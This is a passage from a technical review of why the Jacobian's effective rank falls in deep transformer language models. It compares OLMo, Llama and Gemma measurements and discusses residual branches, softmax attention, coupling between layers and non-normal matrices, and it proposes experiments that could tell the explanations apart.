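The comparison uses OLMo's weights from step 0 (when they are random), step 471,000 (a third of the way through pretraining), and the final step (about 1.41 million). The architecture and the 1,000 Wikipedia passages stay the same, so any difference must come from how training changed the weights.

At step 0, the last block alone has an effective rank of 4,006 (with squared shares), close to the maximum of 4,096. The product of all 32 blocks has an effective rank of 326, which falls to about 42 by the final step, 471,000. Fernando and Guitchounts show the later rank only in a plot. The eigenvalues are close to 1 at step 0 in every block except the first, and they have spread out by the final step. The comparison includes no checkpoint in between, so it can't show whether these changes happened in the first few thousand steps or gradually.

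The paper calls the collapse "not architectural" and describes the final rank as "two orders of magnitude below initialization". The second description is true of the numbers it compares, but they come from different networks: the final rank of 42 is for a trained stack of 32 blocks, while the initial rank of 4,006 is for a single untrained block. In the full stack, stacking the untrained blocks lowers the rank from a possible 4,096 to 326, a factor of 12.6, and training then lowers it to 42, a further factor of 7.8.

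Gains multiply from block to block, so it makes sense to measure the loss of rank on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the untrained network accounts for 55 percent of the total loss. If we count lost dimensions instead, it accounts for 93 percent.

### The limit of 512 directions

The 55 percent figure is probably too high, because the cutoff at 512 singular values described earlier also applies to OLMo's products. The cutoff keeps only 512 of the last block's output directions, so the effective rank computed for the untrained stack could not exceed 512. The 4,006 figure comes from a full decomposition, so the two step-0 figures aren't comparable.

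The limit matters less for the trained model, because a few directions hold most of its squared gain. The untrained spectrum is much flatter, so the 3,584 missing directions could hold a large share of the total squared gain. The size of that share depends on how large OLMo's branches are at initialization, which depends on where normalization sits in the model.

### Why the untrained network loses rank

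OLMo 3 uses Output-Norm, whereas Llama uses Pre-Norm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a study of how language models decide to refuse requests, reports that OLMo 3 normalizes the output of each branch before adding it to the stream. When the study left out this step, its reconstruction of what the attention heads write was about three times too large. Llama 3.1 needed no such correction. *ArchSpace* (2026), which trains smaller models with the OLMo 3 design, describes the same placement of the normalization.

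Under Output-Norm, every attention or feedforward layer adds a vector with a root mean square (RMS) of 1 to the residual stream. These vectors are nearly perpendicular at initialization, so after s layers the stream's RMS is about √s. The next layer turns this input into an output with an RMS of 1, so its branch-to-skip ratio is about 1/√s. Over OLMo's 64 layers (two per block), the ratio falls from 1 at the second layer to 0.13 at the last.

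At the first layer, the stream contains only the token's embedding. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the previous version, all of OLMo 2's parameters start with a standard deviation of 0.02. If OLMo 3 kept this setting, its first branch turns a vector of size 0.02 into one of size 1, a ratio of 50. The skip connection then contributes almost nothing, and the layer loses rank like a layer in a plain network. The same happens in GPT-2, and Everett left the first block out of several plots because the small incoming stream inflates its branch Jacobian.

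If we treat each branch as a product of two random Gaussian matrices, the wide-matrix calculation gives the untrained stack a participation ratio of

4,096 / (1 + 2/1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/64) ≈ 390.

The corresponding effective rank is about 580 for the full spectrum. Keeping only 512 output directions lowers it to about 310, close to the reported 326. For the last block alone, the same method gives about 3,970, compared with the reported 4,006.

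The agreement is closer than the assumptions justify, because OLMo's feedforward layers use gates and averaging Jacobians over passages probably removes some of these layers' response. But a plain product of 32 Gaussian matrices would have an effective rank of only about 150 under the same limit, so the untrained figure fits the residual view much better than the view that depth alone determines the rank.

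If we use 580 instead of 326, the untrained network accounts for a factor of 7 and training for a further factor of about 14. On a logarithmic scale, a little over 40 percent of the loss is then present before training. Fernando and Guitchounts examined an untrained checkpoint only for OLMo, and the split could be quite different in other models. If Llama also started near 580, training would account for about 70 percent of its fall to 6.7 on the same scale.

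### What OLMo's start implies for Pre-Norm models

Most current models use Pre-Norm, which starts with only a slightly higher rank than Output-Norm in Everett's experiments. OLMo should therefore be a reasonable guide to a Pre-Norm model with initial weights of the usual size.

The OLMo result is a worse guide to Pre-Norm models that start with small branches. Under Output-Norm, multiplying a branch's last matrix by a positive constant changes nothing, because the normalization divides the constant out. Under Pre-Norm, shrinking that matrix shrinks the branch and raises the initial rank. A Pre-Norm model that starts this way would lose more rank in training to reach the same spectrum as OLMo.

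OLMo also normalizes the queries and keys inside attention, but this has no effect on these single-token Jacobians. *Peri-LN* (2025), a study of normalization placement, compares this step to Pre-Norm because it comes just before the attention calculation.

### Branch sizes after training

The residual view could explain some of the effect of training if training makes the branches larger. As estimated earlier, trained Llama's branch-to-skip ratio falls from about 3.6 in the early layers to 0.6 in the late ones if branch and identity are uncorrelated. The early value is uncertain, since a correlation of −0.2 would lower it to 1.8 and a correlation of +0.2 would raise it to 6.9. The late value stays between 0.5 and 0.7 in both cases.

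For a block close to the identity, the effective rank is roughly n e^(−r²), where n is the width and r is the relative size of the residual branch. The last block of untrained OLMo has an effective rank of 4,006, which implies that r is about 0.15. In Llama's late blocks, r is about four times as large, although part of the difference may come from the architecture.

The paper's text gives no branch ratios for OLMo, but it does give a related measure called self-alignment, the overlap between the 64 input directions that a block stretches most and the 64 output directions it sends them to. Self-alignment is 1 for the identity and other symmetric matrices, and about 0.016 for unrelated directions at width 4,096. In Llama, the branch alone stays below about 0.2 in every layer, so a high value for the whole block indicates that the skip connection dominates.

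| Model | Self-alignment, early blocks | Middle blocks | Late blocks | Effective rank of full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 | About 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, trained | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 | 5.9 |

The first block of untrained OLMo has a self-alignment of 0.016, as expected if its branch dominates the skip connection. The remaining untrained blocks are close to the identity, and training moves them away from it. The networks with lower self-alignment in their early and middle blocks also have lower rank, as the residual view predicts. But this comparison covers only four networks, and self-alignment depends on more than the size of the branch. A branch that is small overall can still lower it by strongly stretching a few directions.

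Everett's measurements on GPT-2 suggest the opposite. They cover the feedforward branches of GPT-2 Small (12 blocks) and GPT-2 Medium (24 blocks) on one fixed prompt. In both models, before and after training, the residual stream grows with depth and the branch-to-skip ratio falls. After training the stream grows faster, mostly in the final blocks, which makes the late branches smaller relative to the skip connection. Everett also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that the deep blocks of trained Pre-Norm language models approach the identity. If only the branches' relative size mattered, training should leave the deep layers of such models with more rank.

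The same measurements show that training makes the branches of different blocks more alike. At initialization, the branch Jacobians are as uncorrelated as random matrices, and their sum is as large as expected for independent terms. After training, the average correlation between blocks is 0.18 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium, and the sum is 1.78 and 2.23 times as large, respectively, as it would be for independent terms. Perfect alignment would make it 3.26 and 4.59 times as large.

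The part that the blocks have in common now accounts for more than two thirds of the sum's squared size. If this part lies in a few directions, it would lower the rank of the whole stack, even though each late branch is small. If it resembles a multiple of the identity, it would flatten the spectrum instead. Everett measured the size of the sum but not its rank, so we can't tell from the GPT-2 results which of these happens. The results also leave out attention. The profiles for single blocks changed with token position, although the correlations did not.

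### Size or structure

Fernando and Guitchounts's experiments on trained blocks suggest that structure matters more than size. In the control described earlier, they kept the part of each block that carries its eigenvalues and replaced the remainder with noise, which raised trained OLMo's effective rank from 55.5 to 349. Deleting the remainder instead raised it to 314. Both values are close to the untrained network's 326. In untrained OLMo, scaling the remainder anywhere between zero and twice its size hardly changes the rank.

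Training therefore seems to lower OLMo's rank mainly through how it arranges the remainder. All these figures are capped at 512, which pushes high ranks towards similar values, so the match is less exact than it looks. Deleting the remainder raises the rank only from 7.1 to 45 in Llama and from 5.9 to 39 in Gemma, so training must have concentrated these two models' sensitivity in the eigenvalue part as well.

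A large change in the Jacobian doesn't require a large change in the rank of the weights. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the attention matrices of a 12-layer model over 30,000 training steps. The number of singular values needed to account for 99 percent of their sum of squares fell only from about 590 to between 550 and 575.

These results also limit what we can conclude from splitting the decay between architecture and training, because training rewrites the weights rather than simply adding to the random network's rank loss. The untrained network's rank shows how much decay random weights produce in this architecture, but not how much of the trained network's decay would remain if one could undo the effects of training.

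### Experiments that would separate the views

The easiest test is to repeat the step-0 calculation with all 4,096 singular values. The estimate above predicts an effective rank of about 580. A value in the thousands would mean that training causes nearly all of the decay, as Fernando and Guitchounts conclude.

Three larger experiments would distinguish between the explanations:

- Researchers could measure full spectra and branch sizes at many checkpoints, especially early ones, in several architectures.
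- They could train transformers that differ only in depth or branch scale. Everett varied both, but measured the Jacobian's rank only at initialization.
- They could train a model on a fixed set of random token sequences until it has memorized them. This gives gradient descent plenty to learn, without any of the regularities of language.

| View | Many checkpoints | Depth and branch scale | Random tokens |
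|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Most of the decay is present at step 0 | Rank falls with depth at any branch scale | Same decay as with ordinary text |
| Skip connections and normalization | Rank follows the branch-to-skip ratio throughout training | Smaller branches keep the rank high after training too | Rank falls only if the branches grow |
| Softmax attention | Rank falls as heads start to choose between a few tokens | Shrinking the attention branches raises the rank most | Rank falls only if heads learn selective patterns |
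| Training, because of gradient descent | Rank falls after step 0 as a few singular values pull ahead | Deeper models end lower even if they start with equal rank | Rank falls about as far as with ordinary text |
| Training, because of the task | Models that predict text equally well end with similar ranks | Final rank depends little on either | Rank stays much higher than with ordinary text |

Testing the softmax predictions requires Jacobians computed with the other tokens present. Researchers would also need spectra from single passages at every checkpoint, because averaging may affect random and trained networks differently. The factor of 7.8 between OLMo's first and last checkpoints could therefore be larger or smaller on individual texts.

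## Whether the softmax is needed for the decay

Removing softmax attention's contribution from the Jacobian should flatten the spectrum if softmax attention causes the low rank, and leave it steep if the cause is depth, branch size or training. No published experiment seems to make this comparison directly, but two of the measurements described earlier happen to leave out the derivative of the softmax, and both still find very low rank.

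### Two measurements without the softmax derivative

In the single-token blocks of Fernando and Guitchounts, the attention weight is always 1, so the softmax derivative is zero. The queries, the keys and the rotation that encodes the token's position have no effect. The attention layer becomes a fixed linear map, W_O W_V, applied to the normalized vector. Products of these blocks still have effective ranks of only about 6 to 42.

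Golden's detached Jacobian includes the other tokens but holds the attention weights fixed, so a change in the input can affect attention's output only through the values. This Jacobian's stable rank is also very low.

Golden's matrix adds up every route from a word in the prompt to the final output, including routes through later tokens, so mixing between tokens could have lowered its rank. The single-token blocks have no such routes. Since the matrix and the blocks are both low-rank, the derivative of the softmax is very probably not necessary for the decay.

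The single-token results also show that low rank doesn't require shared value heads. Llama's 8 value heads restrict what each attention layer can read from the residual stream. OLMo has 32, as many as it has query heads, so its attention layers can read the whole stream, but its effective rank still falls steeply.

### What these measurements leave open

The softmax derivative may still raise or lower the effective rank. Suppose a Jacobian with the attention pattern frozen has a gain of 1 in seven directions and 0 in the rest. If heads that split their attention between positions add one direction with a gain of 5, the effective rank (with squared shares) falls from 7 to 2.6. If they instead add seven directions with a gain of 1, it rises to 14.

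Both measurements keep the value and output matrices, and the single-token blocks give these matrices too much weight. In a real text, a head might put 5 percent of its attention on the current token and the rest on earlier ones. A change in the current token's value then reaches the head's output at 5 percent of its size, but in the isolated block it arrives at full size. The isolated block's feedforward layer also receives a different input than it would in a real text, because the attention output contains only the token's own value. If the trained value and output matrices favour a few directions, the isolated blocks could exaggerate the effect.

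Golden's method can't test Li and Yao's claim that softmax makes the attention matrix itself nearly low-rank, because freezing the matrix doesn't change its rank.

The softmax could also affect the decay through training. Both studies used models trained with softmax attention, so the softmax influenced the gradients that shaped the value, output and feedforward matrices. Removing the softmax derivative from a trained model's Jacobian doesn't undo that influence.

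### Attention layers against feedforward layers

If attention were mainly responsible, we would expect attention layers to have more uneven Jacobians than feedforward layers. Fernando and Guitchounts don't separate the two. They attribute the low rank to the "trained non-normal feedforward", but they use this term for what remains of a whole block's Jacobian after removing its eigenvalue part, so their result doesn't show that feedforward layers in particular are responsible.

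*Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers* (Vo and Tong, 2025), a four-page workshop paper on GPT-2, directly compares attention with the feedforward layers. Vo and Tong split a small Shakespeare corpus into sentences of at most 100 tokens and differentiated each attention and feedforward branch, without its skip connection, with respect to the last token's vector. The attention calculation includes the other tokens, so it includes the softmax derivative. They conclude from 300 samples that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions than the feedforward layers do.

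This conclusion conflicts with the paper's own definition of decay, which is the second-largest singular value divided by the largest. The paper reports higher values for attention, but a higher ratio means the two largest singular values are closer together, so attention's largest singular value would be less dominant. Perhaps the paper plots something other than this ratio, but the values appear only in a boxplot.

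Even a correct ratio would show little about rank, because it ignores the rest of the spectrum. If the only nonzero singular values are 10 and 9, the ratio is 0.9 and the participation ratio is about 2. With one value of 10 and 767 values of 5, the ratio falls to 0.5, but the participation ratio is about 759 out of a possible 768. The paper calls its analysis preliminary, and the analysis provides almost no evidence for either side.

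Vo and Tong also report that the largest singular value is typically between 15 and 45 in GPT-2's middle layers, and higher in the first and last layers. Their text doesn't give separate figures for the attention and feedforward branches. If either branch had a gain of 30 in one direction and zero in all others, adding the skip connection's gain of 1 in every direction would give a participation ratio between 3 and 4 out of 768.

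Golden's stable ranks for the attention and feedforward outputs don't show whether the softmax is needed either. Those measured from the embeddings include all earlier layers, so a very uneven attention layer near the start could lower the stable rank of every feedforward layer after it. Golden also plots each part's own transform, which avoids this problem, but doesn't compare attention with feedforward in the discussion.

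Fernando and Guitchounts have most of what a better test would need, because they recorded the residual stream before the attention layer and again before the feedforward layer in every block. From these vectors, they could compute the feedforward layers' Jacobians at the points the model reached and multiply them with the attention branches left out. They could then do the same for the attention layers with the feedforward branches left out, though they would have to allow for Llama's shared value heads. If the feedforward product alone had an effective rank near 7 in Llama, attention would not be needed for the decay in the trained model.

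### Models with and without attention

Softmax attention doesn't seem to guarantee a steep spectrum. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, compared linear maps between the activations of successive layers in four models that all use softmax attention. In GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, which predict the next token, the singular values drop sharply in the middle layers and recover later. In RoBERTa, which learned to fill in hidden words and lets tokens attend in both directions, they decline gently in every layer.

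The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, because RoBERTa differs from the others in both its task and its attention mask. The maps also come from a regression, so they describe how activations vary across texts rather than how the model responds to a small change. Fernando and Guitchounts note that the maps explain only about 62 percent of the output in deeper layers.

The opposite comparison needs networks without attention. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* and Everett found that such networks can lose rank with random weights, and Feng and colleagues found the same loss of rank in trained image classifiers. But no one appears to have published the singular-value spectrum of the Jacobian for a trained language model without attention.

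The closest result concerns Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with an internal state, which it updates at every token. Chae (2026), in *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, computed the eigenvalues of single-block Jacobians in Mamba-370M, which has 48 blocks of width 1,024. The paper compares them with eigenvalues from the transformer Pythia-410M. It converts each eigenvalue ζ into a decay rate,

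λ = −ln |ζ|,

so eigenvalues just below 1 in absolute value have rates just above zero. Near zero, the density of these rates is proportional to λ^β, with β about −0.17 for Mamba and about −0.1 for the transformer. Both densities are therefore nearly flat.

Chae takes the similarity as evidence that different architectures can develop the same collective dynamics, but the skip connection is a simpler explanation. With 512 tokens, about 30 percent of the Mamba block's eigenvalues have absolute values between 0.951 and 0.9999, the range Chae used to fit β. A skip connection tends to keep eigenvalues near 1, and if they are spread smoothly around that value, the density of λ near zero will be roughly flat whatever the branch computes.

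The eigenvalues also don't determine the rank. The matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but its singular values are about 100 and 0.01. Chae shows that when tokens can't influence earlier ones, the eigenvalues of the full-sequence Jacobian are those of its same-token blocks, so they contain no information about how a change in one token affects another. The comparison therefore can't show whether Mamba's Jacobian has a flatter spectrum than a transformer's.

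### Feedforward stacks trained on synthetic sequences

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained a stack of six feedforward blocks of width 64, with skip connections but no attention, to predict hidden tokens in sequences. Each token was one of 16 possible tokens and depended only on the one before it. On sequences with short correlations, the effective rank of the token vectors (with unsquared shares) fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 after the last block. Before training, it fell only from 16.0 to 15.2.

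A trained network can therefore make its token vectors nearly alike without any attention. The experiment provides very little evidence about the Jacobian, though. Without attention or position information, every occurrence of a token produces the same vector, so each layer has only 16 distinct vectors. The Jacobian depends on how the network responds to small changes around those vectors, and their similarity doesn't determine that.

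The training task further weakens the inference. The researchers replaced each hidden token with a vector of zeros and calculated the loss only at those positions. As they acknowledge, a network that processes each position separately can do no better there than predict the overall token frequencies. All its gradients therefore come from a single input, the zero vector. It could learn those frequencies by adding the same large vector at every position, which would lower the effective rank of the token vectors but leave the Jacobian unchanged.

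A follow-up, *Relevant and Irrelevant* (Haggi-Mani and Rish, 2026), compared the same kind of stack with a version that had one attention head per block. On sequences with long correlations, the effective rank of the token vectors fell from 12.7 to 1.8 in the stack without attention. With attention, it rose from 12.9 to 25.4 after the first block and was still 24.0 at the end. The earlier paper had reported no collapse on such sequences in a stack of the same size, so the result may depend on details of the training run.

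The follow-up also includes a measurement closer to a Jacobian. The researchers changed the first token of a sequence along various directions and tracked the angle between the original and altered vectors through the layers. They fitted an exponential decay to each change and reported its decay length in layers. On long-correlation data, the decay lengths ranged from 1.78 to 2.32 layers without attention and from 1.27 to 6.84 with it.

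Those ranges imply that after six layers with attention, the most persistent change is about 7 times as large as the least persistent one, compared with only about 1.5 times without attention. (These estimates assume that the changes start at the same size, and they use square roots to convert the paper's cosine distances to angles.) Attention therefore made the network's sensitivity more uneven on these data, as the softmax view predicts. On short-correlation data, attention mainly made changes fade faster, with decay lengths of 0.60 to 1.39 layers.

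This is the best available evidence from a matched comparison that attention can make sensitivity uneven, but it is limited. Each model has only six layers, the exponential fits are approximate, and the directions are not singular directions. The model with attention also has more parameters, about 300,000 compared with 200,000, and it learned to use context, which the model without attention can't do. The difference in sensitivity could therefore come from attention itself or from what attention allowed the network to learn.

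### Experiments that would decide the question

The easiest experiment requires no training. Researchers could run a model on a full text and compute its Jacobian twice, once in the ordinary way and once with only the attention weights held constant. The text, model weights and activations would be identical, so any difference between the spectra would come from the softmax derivative. Golden computed both ordinary and detached Jacobians for several models to see which reproduced the output, but the detached ones also hold the gates and normalization constant, which this test should not do.

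Testing whether softmax matters during training requires models that differ only in how tokens exchange information. Sigmoid attention would be a useful intermediate case, because it sets each token's weight independently but keeps the weights positive, so it still tends to average tokens. Linear attention, which computes weights without a softmax, and Mamba-style layers would differ more from standard attention. The models should reach similar losses, since otherwise a difference in rank might reflect how much each had learned.

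A third experiment would vary the number of value heads. In a model of width 4,096, an attention layer with 32, 8, 2 or 1 value heads of width 128 could read at most 4,096, 1,024, 256 or 128 directions through the values, respectively. The three models that Fernando and Guitchounts measured fit the idea that fewer value heads lower the rank. OLMo, with 32, has the highest effective rank, and Llama, with 8, and Gemma, with 2, have far lower ones. But OLMo also places its normalization differently from Llama, and the Gemma model had been instruction-tuned, so the pattern could easily have other causes.

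| View | Attention weights frozen or free | Trained with or without softmax | More value heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Similar spectra | Similar spectra at equal depth | Little change |
| Skip connections and normalization | Similar unless freezing changes the branch sizes | Similar if the branch-to-skip ratios match | Rank changes only if the branch sizes do |
| Softmax attention | Rank is lower with free weights, mainly where heads divide attention among a few tokens | Spectrum is much flatter without softmax | Rank rises, if narrow heads are the cause |
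| Training | Both spectra become much steeper during training | Similar spectra at equal loss | Little change at equal loss |
| Averaging and coordinates | Both spectra flatten on single texts or in better coordinates | Similar spectra under the same measurement | Little change |

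## Whether successive layers reinforce the same directions

A stack of layers can have a low-rank Jacobian for two reasons. Individual layers may stretch some directions so much more than others that almost any product of their Jacobians does too. Or each layer may stretch some directions only mildly more than others, but the next layer stretches the same directions again, so the effect compounds. Researchers disagree about which happens in transformers, partly because they measure alignment between layers in different ways.

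Consider two matrices, A with rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and B with rows (0, 1) and (4, 0). Both have singular values 4 and 1, and both stretch the input (1, 0) fourfold. A leaves the result along (1, 0), while B turns it to (0, 1). Applying each matrix twice gives

A² = rows (16, 0) and (0, 1), B² = rows (4, 0) and (0, 4).

The matrix A stretches the same direction both times, so its square has singular values 16 and 1. B stretches one direction the first time and the other direction the second time, so its square has singular values 4 and 4 and stretches all directions equally, even though the two copies of B have the same input directions and the same output directions. In a plain product, reinforcement depends on whether one layer's strong output direction matches the next layer's strong input direction.

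### Coupled blocks

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, the first version of their paper on block coupling, looked for shared directions in 38 open language models. They computed each block's branch Jacobian R for tokens in their real context. For each pair of blocks i and j they then formed the matrix

U_jᵀ R_i V_j,

where V_j and U_j hold the leading input and output directions of block j. The matrix is diagonal if block i sends each of block j's leading input directions to the matching output direction.

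With the top 30 directions, trained models show a clear diagonal even when i and j are different blocks. The same models with random weights show one only when i = j, where it is guaranteed. Aubry and colleagues call this shared structure coupling. In the later version of their paper, coupling grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Everett's finding that the branch Jacobians of trained GPT-2 models are correlated fits this result.

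Models with stronger coupling also tend to do better on benchmarks. The first version reports an R² of 0.72 between coupling and benchmark scores, leaving out models tuned for code or instructions, and the later version reports 0.80. However, the first version measures misalignment by the size of the off-diagonal entries without dividing by the size of the Jacobian, so a model whose branches barely respond to those directions would be rated as well aligned without any coupling. The diagonals in the plots are better evidence than the correlation.

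The idea that successive layers reinforce the same directions came from work on image classifiers. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2023) found that the leading singular directions of different blocks line up in trained residual networks, but not at initialization. The number of aligned directions is at most the number of classes, and the alignment grows stronger with stochastic depth, a training method that randomly skips blocks.

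When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections, the alignment disappeared. One likely reason is that each layer can then use its own coordinates for its output, and the next layer can learn to read them. Two layers therefore need not share the same output directions, although each layer's output directions could still match the next layer's input directions, as in the balanced linear networks described earlier.

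Alignment alone doesn't guarantee a low rank. In these classifiers, a block's largest singular value is roughly 1/L, where L is the number of blocks. Even if every block stretches the same direction without rotating it, the total gain is (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which is less than 2.72. With ten such directions in a stream of width 512, the participation ratio would still be about 316. Aubry and colleagues found no consistent scaling of this kind in trained language models, so shared directions could have much larger gains there.

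### Outputs and the next layer's inputs

Fernando and Guitchounts calculated how much of the space spanned by each block's 64 leading output directions lies within the span of the next block's 64 leading input directions. This is the overlap that matters in a plain matrix product. The score is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Model | Whole block, relative to chance | Branch only, relative to chance |
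|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.64 | Slightly raised in late layers |

They conclude that layers coordinate weakly at most. All three trained models have a peak at the last pair of blocks, where Llama's score reaches 0.068. In OLMo, the branch scores also rise to between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14.

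These scores are small, but a small overlap can be enough to change the rank. Two random sets of 64 directions in 4,096 dimensions have a total overlap equivalent to one shared direction, so adding one perfectly matched direction would only double the score. Scores in trained OLMo rise by that much on average. If the matched direction had by far the largest gain, the product's singular values could be very uneven. OLMo's middle layers have an overlap equivalent to 6 to 10 matched directions.

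### How both findings can be true

Coupling compares one layer's outputs with another's, and likewise their inputs, while the overlap score compares one layer's outputs with the next layer's inputs. For example, two copies of B are perfectly coupled, but their overlap score for the leading direction is zero.

Coupling between blocks matters because the skip connection adds the one-branch paths R₁ and R₂ to the two-branch path R₂R₁. If the two branches share input directions and share output directions, they reinforce each other in the sum R₁ + R₂, even if R₂R₁ is zero. The blocks don't have to be adjacent, because the skip connection carries a direction past any number of layers. An overlap score for adjacent blocks misses reinforcement between distant blocks.

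But the reinforcement is much weaker than in a plain product of aligned layers. Suppose 32 branches each have a gain of 0.1 in the same input direction v and write to the same output direction u. If u = v, the gain of the whole stack is 1.1³², or about 21. If u is perpendicular to v, no branch reads what another wrote, so the contributions add instead of multiplying, and the largest singular value is only 3.5.

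Aubry and colleagues use the first case to explain why the stream grows exponentially with depth in trained models. They assume that blocks share the same input and output directions, and that each branch's input directions coincide with its output directions. The second assumption looks doubtful in Llama, where the overlap between a branch's own leading input and output directions stays below about 0.2.

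We can also use that overlap to compare the two papers. If neighbouring blocks shared all their leading directions, the overlap between one branch's outputs and the next branch's inputs would equal the overlap within a single branch. Llama's average overlap between branches is 0.019. Comparing the overlaps between and within branches at each layer would show how closely its neighbouring blocks are coupled by this measure.

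The papers also differ in the Jacobians they use. Aubry and colleagues used Jacobians for individual prompts and included the other tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts took singular directions from averaged single-token Jacobians. Averaging could remove directions that neighbouring layers share only on a particular text.

### Non-normal matrices and transient growth

Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the low rank to non-normality. A matrix is normal if it commutes with its transpose, as symmetric matrices and rotations do. Its eigenvectors are then perpendicular, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can be a very poor guide to what happens to a vector the first few times the matrix is applied.

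Take the matrix with rows (0.8, 2) and (0, 0.8). Both its eigenvalues are 0.8, so repeated application must eventually shrink every vector. But the vector (0, 1) first grows, because its second coordinate keeps feeding the first:

| Applications | Length of the result, starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.6 |

This temporary increase is called transient growth. The fourth power of the matrix has singular values of about 4.1 and 0.04, although both its eigenvalues are about 0.41. Non-normality can therefore make a product's singular values very uneven even when its eigenvalues are equal. A transformer has only a few dozen blocks, so this growth may not die out before the output.

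Any square matrix J can be split into an eigenvalue part and a non-normal part by the Schur decomposition,

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*,

where Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues, N has entries only above the diagonal, and Q is a change to perpendicular coordinates, usually complex ones (Q* reverses it). In the example, N contains only the 2. The squared size of N is the squared size of J minus the sum of the squared absolute eigenvalues.

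In Llama, the size of N relative to the whole Jacobian falls from 0.91 near the start of the network to 0.47 near the end, so N's share of the sum of squares falls from about 83 percent to 22 percent.

### Removing the non-normal part

N is the remainder that Fernando and Guitchounts replaced with noise in the control described earlier. In their main experiment, they multiplied N in every block by a factor c, kept Λ and Q fixed, and recalculated the effective rank of the full product. Setting c to 0 removes the non-normal part, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model.

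| Model | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | Rise when N is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 6.4 times |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 5.7 times |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 6.6 times |

In trained models, unlike in untrained OLMo, the rank clearly depends on N.

The experiment doesn't show that layers reinforce each other, because removing N changes several things at once. Every block's singular values become the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the singular values within a single block may become more even. Each block's input and output directions now coincide, and the blocks shrink, most at the start of the network. The higher rank could come from any of these changes.

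The noise control rules out the size of N as a sufficient explanation. But the noise also changes each block's singular values, so this control can't separate the effect of unevenness within blocks from the effect of alignment between them either.

Another control repeats the experiment on R = J − I to check whether the skip connection causes the effect. The results are nearly the same, with rises of 7.7, 5.6 and 6.7 times. But they have to be similar, because subtracting the identity changes Λ but not N, so adding it back after scaling N gives the same block as before. This control therefore doesn't rule out a role for the skip connection. The small differences probably arise because a matrix has several Schur decompositions, one for each order of its eigenvalues.

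The experiment shows that the low rank comes from N, but not how N came to have this structure. A large Gaussian matrix is also non-normal, with N accounting for about half the sum of squares, but a product of 32 such matrices has a far higher rank than Llama's. Training must therefore have given N a particular structure, and gradient descent and the demands of the task are both possible reasons.

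### Giving each block random directions

The most informative control for alignment replaces Q with an independent random Q for each block. This preserves every block's singular values and eigenvalues but destroys any relation between the directions of different blocks. Llama's effective rank rises from 7.1 to 16.5, and trained OLMo's rises from 55.5 to 305.

This control is equivalent to inserting a random rotation between every pair of neighbouring blocks. Each block becomes G J G*, where G is that block's random complex rotation. When the blocks are multiplied, the G* of one block multiplies the G of the block before it, and their product is a single random rotation. Apart from these rotations, only the singular values of the blocks affect the rank.

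The two models therefore seem to reach low rank in different ways. In Llama, the unevenness of single blocks is enough to produce most of the drop in rank, and using the blocks' actual directions instead of random ones lowers it by a further factor of 2.3. In OLMo, the actual directions lower the rank by a factor of 5.5, and probably more, since these calculations keep only 512 singular values. With random directions, trained OLMo's rank is close to the untrained network's 326. The small overlaps in OLMo may therefore matter a great deal, and so may directions shared between distant blocks.

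A few very uneven blocks could explain the Llama result. If random rotations separate L wide blocks with participation ratios P₁, P₂ and so on, the ratio P of their product satisfies

1/P ≈ 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ + … + 1/P_L − (L − 1)/n,

where n is the width. At width 4,096, 32 blocks with a participation ratio of 2,000 each give a product with a ratio of about 119. Lowering just one of them to 20 brings the product down to 17. The block with a ratio of 9 mentioned earlier could have a similar effect if it belongs to Llama.

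Fernando and Guitchounts report no random-direction control for Gemma. Both results also use averaged single-token Jacobians, so they may not hold for individual texts.

### Alignment as a result of separation

Low rank can also cause alignment. Theorem 6.1 of *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* concerns a product AB in which B is fixed and the leading singular values of A become increasingly separated. If B doesn't collapse A's leading input directions, the leading output directions of AB converge to those of A. The error shrinks in proportion to the ratios between A's singular values.

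If A stretches one direction much more than the others, it maps almost any input close to the same output direction, so B, which acts first, hardly affects the leading output direction of AB. For example, let B have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). If A multiplies the two coordinates by 2 and 1, the leading output direction of AB is 32 degrees away from A's. If A multiplies them by 100 and 1, the difference is 0.6 degrees.

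In a deep network, A can be the product of the later layers' Jacobians and B the product of the earlier ones. The theorem then compares part of the stack with the whole. It doesn't imply that the output directions one layer amplifies most align with the input directions the next layer amplifies most, and it applies even to random layers that have no such alignment.

In the paper's experiments with random matrices of width 128, the output directions of the later half of a stack match those of the full stack more closely as the stack gets deeper. Their correlation, which is 1 when the directions match in order, is 0.26 for 2 layers, 0.49 for 10 and 0.84 for 20. In a gated network trained on MNIST, the alignment is stronger and also appears when the later part contains fewer layers.

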